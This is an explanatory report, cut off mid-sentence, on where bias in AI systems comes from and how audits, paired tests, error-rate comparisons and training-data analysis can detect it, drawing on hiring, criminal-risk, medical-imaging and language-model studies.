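# Where bias in AI systems comes from and how human oversight can catch it

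## What AI bias is and where it can come from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people, or the options it chooses between, differently in ways that its purpose does not justify. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, hospitals to read scans, and lenders to rate risk. One system may handle millions of cases in the same way, so even a small bias can affect many people. Some biases come from the data used to train the system. Others arise during training or once the system is in use, and some have no known cause.

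*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked fourteen large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to act as hiring managers and answer yes or no to giving candidates a phone interview. The study used 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, built for real US job postings. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in name, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates ((953 − 443) / 24,024).

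A test like this, which changes one cue and compares the two answers, is called a paired test. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends. A disparity is any measured difference between groups in a rate like this, or in how often the system makes mistakes. Here the disparity is also a bias, because a name has no bearing on how well someone would do the job.

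### Disparity, statistical error and unfair treatment

Bias is harder to establish with real applicants, because their qualifications differ as well as their names. Suppose a warehouse's screener recommends 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 240 of 1,000 women (24%). If the job is driving a forklift and fewer of the women hold the licence, that difference may justify the six-point gap. It doesn't justify the gap if the gap persists among licence holders or the job never involves a forklift. People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the screener is biased, and different fairness measures can give different answers for the same screener.

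Even a paired test needs care, because the two versions may differ in more than gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations, the male version got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with the same wording in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. The effect of those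 words could still hurt women if people tend to describe them that way. The wording would then be a proxy for gender, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

Statisticians use "bias" in a narrower sense, to mean the average estimate minus the true value. A screener that rates every applicant five points too high is statistically biased but treats no group worse than another. If managers rated women unfairly low, a screener trained to predict those ratings might have no average error for men or women and still be unfair.

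Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, write that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias. This is true only because they count faulty measurements and labels as statistical bias; under a narrower definition that excludes these, the managers' ratings are a counterexample. They also point out that some biases are useful. Autocorrect would be worthless if it did not favour "the" over "teh". They give the example of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses one cheats the other players, but students harm no one by building one for a class challenge in which everyone's grade rises with the number of sixes.

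This is why the definition of bias needs the clause about purpose. The International Organization for Standardization's definition has no such clause and counts any systematic difference in treatment as bias. Discrimination law separates disparate treatment, where someone intentionally disadvantages a protected group, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral has a discriminatory effect. An AI screener with no information about race or sex can still have a disparate impact if it relies on proxies for them.

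### Where bias can enter

Some biases begin when developers decide what the system should predict. One widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, so the algorithm understated their needs.

The largest stage of a language model's training is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text from websites, books and forums. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to make the words that came next more probable. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, along with whatever associations between groups and traits the text contains. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities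 that models assign to matched sentences, such as one that describes Italy as full of lazy people and one that says "diligent" instead. In a small model, OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pre-training. It tended to be stronger where the words in question appeared together more often in the training text.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which people or a scoring program rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Both the examples and the ratings can introduce bias. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models on a hiring task before and after post-training, and found the post-trained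 versions 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. The effect can be much larger on other subjects. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

Training is often simpler for systems that do a single task, such as reading x-rays. Developers train them on labelled examples, such as scans with a diagnosis attached. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Types of Bias* lists several ways this can go wrong. The sample may include too few people from a group, or the labels may be less accurate for that group. Developers may also use one model for populations that differ too much to share it, or test the model on people unlike its eventual users.

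Finally, bias can come from how a system is used. An employer, for example, writes the instructions, chooses the passing score, and applies the system to its own applicants, who may not resemble the people in the training data. The world also changes after training ends. A model that predicted shoppers' behaviour well can become inaccurate once they move online, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

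### Inherited, emergent and unexplained bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential classification in 1996, well before language models. They defined a biased computer system as one that discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so neither a one-off injustice nor a harmless regular error would qualify. They then sorted biases into three categories by origin:

- Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. One of their examples was a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981. The act recognised a man as the father only of his legitimate children, so the program did the same, and would have continued to do so after a repeal.
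- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from modelling decisions. If a screen has room for only ten candidates and lists them alphabetically, people called Young will get less attention than people called Adams.
- Emergent bias arises in use, when the users or the circumstances are not those the designers had in mind. The software that assigns US medical graduates to hospitals dates from a time when few married couples applied together, and it served couples badly once more of them did.

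Later authors use "emergent" more loosely. Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, applies it to unexpected biases that arise from the interaction between a model's parameters and its training data, without reference to how people use the model. Yahia and colleagues describe bias as "emerging" in pre-training, but they mean only that it appears then, and their evidence suggests that the model absorbed it from the training text.

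To fix a bias, it helps to know whether it was already in the training data. An inherited bias reproduces a pattern, a gap or a faulty label in that data. In this report, an emergent bias is one that is absent from the training data and arises from the training process or from the system's use. This definition covers Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias and part of their technical bias. A bias is unexplained if people have measured it but have not found its cause. Once they find the cause, it is no longer unexplained, even if the system has not changed.

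The stage at which a bias appears is not enough to identify its type. Fine-tuning examples are training data too, so a model can inherit a bias from them in post-training. Bone and colleagues traced the increased age bias in the Olmo family of models to supervised fine-tuning. That considerably narrows the search for the cause, but does not show whether the examples themselves disfavoured older people.

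In the résumé test, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the fourteen models that favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, which is plausible, but they could not check this because they tested only finished models. They also did not trace the source of GPT-3.5-turbo's bias. It is similar to the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers, so the model may have inherited it, but the similarity does not prove this.

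An emergent bias, however, can have a thorough explanation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest. A habit learned from internet text should have been spread more evenly. Staff then compared answers with and without creature words to the same training tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for the answers with creature words.

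The model also began to mention goblins when the Nerdy instructions were absent. OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, since the rates with and without those instructions rose together and by nearly the same proportion. The bias only affected the model's choice of metaphors and harmed nobody, but a reward that accidentally favoured one group of applicants could work in the same way. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which could have got there if a model's answers were reused as training examples. A bias that emerged in one model can become an inherited bias in its successor.

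Bias in AI systems that read chest x-rays was at first unexplained, but later proved to be at least partly inherited. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that AI systems were more likely to miss disease in patients from under-served groups. *Reading Race* (2021) looked for the cause of such disparities and found, unexpectedly, that models could identify a patient's race from the image alone. The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, ruled out several obvious explanations, including body-mass index and diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, body-mass index alone predicted race at 0.55, while the image models scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index.

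*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the models' recognition of race depended partly on how staff had taken the x-rays. Correcting for this reduced the models' underdiagnosis bias, so they had inherited part of that bias from a pattern in their training images. The rest may have other causes.

### Where people can step in

People can catch a bias before a system is released, as it makes each decision, or afterwards. Before release, developers can correct the training data, run paired tests and hold back a system that fails them. Ferrara adds that subject experts can give feedback during fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high risk and calls for conformity assessments at this stage.

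Once the system is running, a human reviewer can check individual outputs and override the system's recommendations. The GPT-3.5-turbo result suggests one limit to this check. A reviewer sees an application under one name, but not the identical application under another name that would have received a different answer, so they can't detect a gap of two in a hundred from any single case. Reviewers may also accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias, and experiments are needed to establish how much they catch. Some applications never reach a reviewer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied screening in which employers were likely to reject, without human review, applicants the system did not recommend.

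Audits examine many decisions at once, which makes small gaps visible. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. People affected by a decision can also challenge it afterward through appeals or lawsuits. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face claims that its AI unlawfully screened out job applicants, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

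## Measuring whether a system treats groups differently

Whether an audit finds that a system treats groups differently depends on which groups the auditor compares and which outcome they measure. A screener that favours young women and disfavours older ones can look neutral in a comparison of all women with all men. Results can also vary by outcome. Keita and colleagues found a consistent gender gap in the models' salary estimates, but only a slight tilt towards management in the jobs they suggested for men.

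### Selection rates, error rates and chance

The next step is to compute each group's selection rate. The warehouse screener in the previous section recommended 30% of men and 24% of women. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators have used since 1978, divides the lower rate by the higher one and flags any result below 0.8. Here the result is exactly 0.8, so the screener passes, but it would fail if it had recommended one fewer woman.

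Because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, it is strict when few people succeed and lenient when most do. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and 9.7% of those with distinctively White names. The gap is 3.2 points, but the ratio of 0.67 fails the rule. A screener that accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.84, though its gap is almost five times as wide.

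The rule also ignores the number of applicants, so the auditor needs a separate test for chance. This test estimates how often a gap at least as large would appear if the system treated both groups alike. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the figure is below 5%, or one in 20. For the warehouse screener, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it is about one in 400, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap even though the screener passes the four-fifths rule. If a small firm's screener recommends five of ten men and three of ten women, its ratio of 0.6 is well below the four-fifths threshold, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about half the time.

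Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were correct, so the auditor also compares error rates. Suppose a system flags patients who may have a disease. Its false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of sick patients it misses. Computing either rate requires knowing who was actually sick, which a hospital can often learn from later tests. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it usually can't measure how many good applicants its screener turned away.

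### The COMPAS dispute

Error rates can also conflict with another reasonable measure of fairness. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS ratings in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of White defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

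Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a medium or high rating had a new arrest. Both sides' numbers were correct. The overall share of defendants with a new arrest, called the base rate, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When base rates differ, a tool cannot in general have both equal error rates and equally reliable ratings.

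For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
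| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag as such a person in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the general relationship in 2017:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

If two groups have different base rates of reoffending, but the false negative rate and the share of flagged people who reoffend are the same for both, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or rare, such as a tool that never raises a false flag. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical risk scores.

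Mathematics does not determine which measure to give up. Equal false positive rates matter to people who will not reoffend, because a wrong flag harms them. Without equal reliability, a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which may be illegal.

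Another problem is that the base rates count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the base rates comes from faulty labels, and a tool that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would pass on the bias in policing. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to trust the labels and which errors do the most harm, preferably before seeing the results. For a job screener, the most important error is usually rejecting people who could do the work.

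### Pooling and sample size

Even a simple selection rate can mislead if it combines different decisions. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs. The screener selects 40% of group A and 60% of group B for job 1, and the reverse for job 2. Each job has a 20-point gap and fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.67. But across both jobs, the screener selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the pooled rates are both 50% and don't show that group A is selected less often for job 1 and group B for job 2.

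Pooling applications across jobs can also create a disparity. Suppose a screener selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 80% of group A apply for the first job and 80% of group B apply for the second, with the rest of each group applying for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. So an auditor with a large collection of applications, such as the four million in the study by Bommasani and colleagues, needs to look at each job separately as well as the total.

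Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison, and small samples hide real gaps. To plan a study, an auditor picks the smallest gap worth finding and works out how many people it takes to detect. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real gap of that size four times out of five. To tell a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%, the number of people needed in each group is:

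(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary. The last term is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a 20-point gap like the ones in the two jobs above takes about 95 people per group, while detecting a gap between 50% and 48% takes about 9,800.

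A person reading cases one at a time cannot see a ten-point gap between groups. A reviewer who reads 20 applications a day, ten from each group, would need almost eight working weeks to read 770, and would have to keep a tally by group.

### Paired tests

A paired test needs far fewer cases, because both versions of an application have the same qualifications. In the name test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (about 6%), and only these pairs carry information about the gap. If names made no systematic difference, the White-named candidate would win about half of them, or 698, give or take 19. The White-named candidate won 953. This comparison is called McNemar's test. With this rate of disagreement, about 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap at the usual standard.

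The researchers made two adjustments that any large audit needs. They used each job posting for four pairs, and answers about the same posting tend to be similar, so the 24,024 pairs hold less information than the same number of independent pairs would. To allow for this, they redrew the set of postings at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. In 95% of the redraws, the gap was between 1.82 and 2.43 points. The second adjustment was needed because they tested fourteen models. If none of the models were biased, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would still have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.36% for each model.

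They ran the same test for gender on thirteen of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps was not statistically significant after the correction.

A pair controls for everything the tester keeps the same, but the cue may convey more than the tester intended. As Keita and colleagues note, a name also hints at education, income and citizenship. The model may also miss the cue. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group behind a full profile, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. A test might therefore find no bias against Native American applicants just because the model failed to identify them as Native American.

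Results also depend on which cue the tester uses to signal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The direction of the bias could also depend on the cue. The same paper describes Vohra and Ravikiran's study of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether they asked the model to rate or rank applicants mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics.

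A model can respond differently to identical requests, so some changes in its answers are noise. An auditor can measure this noise by sending the same application twice, or by swapping one White name for another, and then check whether swapping a White name for a Black one has a larger effect.

Unrealistic prompts are a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues showed each model a short structured profile and required a one-word answer, whereas an employer's prompt may include long résumés, company details and hiring criteria. Karvonen and Marks (2025), as summarised by Keita and colleagues, found that simple instructions against bias failed once they added realistic context to the prompt. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Someone who tested only the bare prompt would have thought the instructions worked. The safest test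 uses the employer's own prompt, job postings and cut-off.

Finally, an average can hide large effects that run in opposite directions, just as pooling can. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly a million résumé summaries that four models wrote for candidates with different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, some decisions changed with the name, in both directions, but no group was consistently disadvantaged. A conventional audit of average gaps might miss these changes. An auditor can catch them by also counting how often a different name leads to a different decision.

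### Models that pass direct questions and fail indirect ones

The simplest way to test a language model for prejudice is to ask it directly. Several studies have found that models give unbiased answers to direct questions but still show bias when a prompt only hints at a person's group or asks for a decision.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. The researchers gave twelve versions of five older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English, and measured which traits the models associated with the writer. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. When asked directly about African Americans,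 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked them only with positive traits, but the same models linked speakers of African American English only with negative ones.

The difference also appeared in hypothetical decisions. With a tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These figures show that dialect alone can shift a decision, but they do not estimate what would happen in a real trial, where a court would have more evidence than a tweet. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results.

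Post-training with human feedback seemed to reduce only the bias that people could see. The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the traits that the models linked directly with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while those linked with the dialect stayed at about −1. GPT-3.5 may also have differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of post-training can even increase bias on indirect word tests.

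The dialect bias persists in some newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate tweets on twelve traits, using 2,019 pairs that had the same meaning in dialect and in standard English. None of these is among the leading models of 2026. All three rated the standard English tweets as more articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the difference within pairs. The gaps were generally larger when a model saw both tweets together, and for DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average. A screener that ranks applicants against each other could therefore be more biased than a test of one applicant at a time would suggest.

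Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contrary to the earlier finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit, but both findings can be true because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, without showing a tweet. It is also unclear how much a low rating for "articulation" reflects prejudice about the writer rather than the informal style of the tweet.

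Word associations show a similar split. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, which it passed. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to tell which person had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each word. A model that gives every wedding word to Julia and every office word to Ben scores 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. If 3 of 7 words in one set and 6 of 7 in the other match the stereotype, the score is 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

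The model has to choose, so even a very weak association can produce an extreme score. "Black" and "white" are also colours, with their own associations with good and bad. It matters more whether the associations affect decisions. Bai and colleagues asked the models to divide two roles between two people, and GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Higher scores on the word test went with more biased decisions. However, the researchers had designed the decisions to mirror the word lists, so the test may predict ordinary decisions less well. GPT-4 was also less biased when they asked a yes-or-no question about one person, which fits the side-by-side results for dialect.

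Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can change the result. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on fifteen of the stereotypes. Turning reasoning on cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, though reasoning may not account for the whole difference because these are separate models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups. This may be because reasoning helps a model recognise a familiar stereotype and avoid it, in which case the model might still show the bias in a task where the stereotype is harder to spot.

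The largest contrast between direct and indirect tests appears when models simulate people. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, had models invent characters of a given gender, race or political ideology, and then decide as those characters whether, for example, to evacuate before a flood. They tested the three kinds of group in four scenarios, for twelve cases in total. GPT-4o showed a significant bias in one case when asked directly which group was most likely to make a given choice, but when it acted as the characters, their decisions differed significantly between groups in eleven. In one scenario, 99 of 100 Asian characters obeyed an official request to stay away from a protest, and none of the Black or Native American characters did.

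Li and colleagues measured each disparity as the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. This measure is never negative, and it grows with the number of groups. Chance cannot explain a result like 99 against none, but if a coin toss decided the outcome for every character in six groups of 100, the gap would still average about 13 points. They therefore simulated how large the gap would be by chance and counted only cases above the 95th percentile of the simulated gaps.

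It is less clear what the gaps mean. The prompt for inventing a character asked how likely that person would be to evacuate, so the model could write a stereotype into the description and then follow it. Without these descriptions, GPT-4o's gender and racial gaps in the flood scenario disappeared. Some differences may also be accurate, since studies have found that women evacuate more often than men. All six real-world differences that the researchers could establish from earlier studies ran in the same direction as the model's. But studies that find no difference are less likely to get published, so the researchers could not check how many of the model's other gaps were false. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o exaggerates group differences when it plays a character, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a real applicant.

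### Searching for biases nobody listed

All these tests start from a group and a suspected stereotype. An open-ended search instead looks through a large amount of a model's writing for any trait that appears more often with one group. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, had models write over 29,000 short stories, set in 87 locations such as schools, about pairs of characters who differed in gender, race or religion. A second language model listed each character's main traits and split compound traits into simple ones. The researchers then merged traits with similar meanings, tested whether each trait's frequency differed between groups, and removed traits that were true by definition, such as "female" for women.

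The search found hundreds of associations for most groups, including some that few people would have thought to test, such as Asian characters as medical professionals and Black characters as entrepreneurs. But many of these could be false alarms. Pan and colleagues kept traits that passed a test at the 5% level. In 2,000 such tests where no real difference exists, about 100 traits will pass by chance. They also required a trait to be more common for the group than for at least one other group. With four racial groups, one trait can meet this condition for three of them. This may partly explain why the stories yielded similar numbers of associations for all four, from 590 to 684.

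The wording of the request also affects the results. When the prompt asked for stories about difficulties and conflicts, the number of associations for women rose from 277 to 524. The researchers checked samples of the second model's work by hand and found that 93% of the traits it listed were correct. This shows the traits were in the stories, but not that the differences between groups were real.

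*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that swaps words in an unfinished sentence such as "She decided to work as", collects hundreds of continuations and displays them as a branching diagram. This can reveal associations that a single answer would probably miss. A language model helps write the lists of substitute words and can introduce biases of its own, so the tool lets a person edit the lists before the search begins. To keep the diagram readable, the tool leaves out rare sentence structures, some of which could contain the bias the user is looking for.

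An auditor can reduce false alarms by using one set of stories to find possible biases and a fresh set to test them, correcting for the number tested. Even a confirmed association may not affect any decision. In the stories about difficulties, for instance, Asian characters often struggled to communicate. To find out whether this association leads a screener to penalise Asian applicants, the auditor can run a paired test on a job that depends on communication.

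## Checking whether the bias came from the training data

Once an audit has confirmed a bias, an investigator can look for a matching pattern in the training data. A match makes it more likely that the system learned the bias from the data, but doesn't prove it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the data, retraining the system and seeing whether the bias changes too.

### Where to look in the data

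A system that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudice in them. In 2014, Amazon began building programs to score job applicants' résumés, as Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years. Most of the résumés came from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the system wasn't treating men and women alike. It marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

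A male majority does not fully explain the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. A word that appears only on women's résumés then does not help a model predict who gets hired. If the company hires 10% of the men but only 5% of the women, the same word predicts rejection, and the model learns to lower the score of résumés that contain it. The majority alone would produce the penalty if the models scored applicants by their resemblance to earlier ones, but Dastin does not report which method Amazon used. In a system that learned from hiring decisions, reviewers can look for a term that marks a group and goes with a lower hiring rate among people with similar qualifications.

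Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people almost at random. Language models learn from much broader text than one company's files, and most of the newer ones that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a screener today has the same bias as Amazon's.

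A system can also fail on people who are missing from its data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two public collections of faces that researchers used to test such programs were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

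Buolamwini and Gebru counted faces in test collections, not in the companies' own training data, so their study doesn't prove that unbalanced training data caused the errors, though people often cite it as proof. Their counts do show how developers could have missed the problem. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one collection, so a program that got a third of them wrong and everyone else right would still score 98.5%.

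An investigator can check for missing groups by counting the training examples for each subgroup and seeing whether error rates are higher where examples are scarce. But equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study in which every model was more accurate for one gender, even though all had been trained on equal numbers of images of women and men.

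All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini found in *Actionable Auditing* that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Companies outside the original audit still had error rates of up to 31% for this group. According to Communications of the ACM, these results do not prove that the audit caused the improvements. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a similar pattern in a later test, where the only company that had not been publicly audited for gender classification had wider gaps than its competitors.

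Sometimes the data are accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues analysed a well-known example, a healthcare algorithm that used medical cost as a proxy for medical need. A hospital used the algorithm's risk scores to help decide which patients to offer extra care, and automatically put forward those above the 97th percentile. The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so testing only how well they predicted costs would have revealed little wrong.

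The researchers instead compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A difference between groups in what a proxy is meant to measure, among people with the same value of the proxy, is a sign of a wrong target. The algorithm's developer confirmed the result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a fix.

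Text can carry bias through which words appear together. Before today's language models, many programs relied on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested embeddings made from a large sample of the web in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They measured, for example, whether European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, then shuffled the names between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. European American names were closer to pleasant words. Men's names were closer to career words, while women's names were closer to family words.

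Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and women correlated at 0.90 with the real share of women in that job. But a screener that used this association to judge an individual applicant would still be biased, because the share of women in a job doesn't show whether a particular woman can do it.

Researchers later tried to remove gender from embeddings by finding a single direction that separates male from female words. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts work from 2020 which argued that hundreds of directions carry information about gender, so deleting one leaves much of it in place. Recent language models have similar associations. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models by giving them a sentence about a person and asking for that person's likely gender. Mentioning a concept associated with women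 raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even when the concept was only part of the scene. Across all concepts, including the concept in the scene had 73% as large an effect as tying it to the person.

### Comparing patterns in the data and in the model

If a model learned its associations from text, they should be strongest where the text links the words most strongly. An investigator can test this by measuring the strength of the associations in the model and in the text for many words, then calculating the correlation.

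Raw counts are a poor measure of how strongly a text links two words, because common words appear near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

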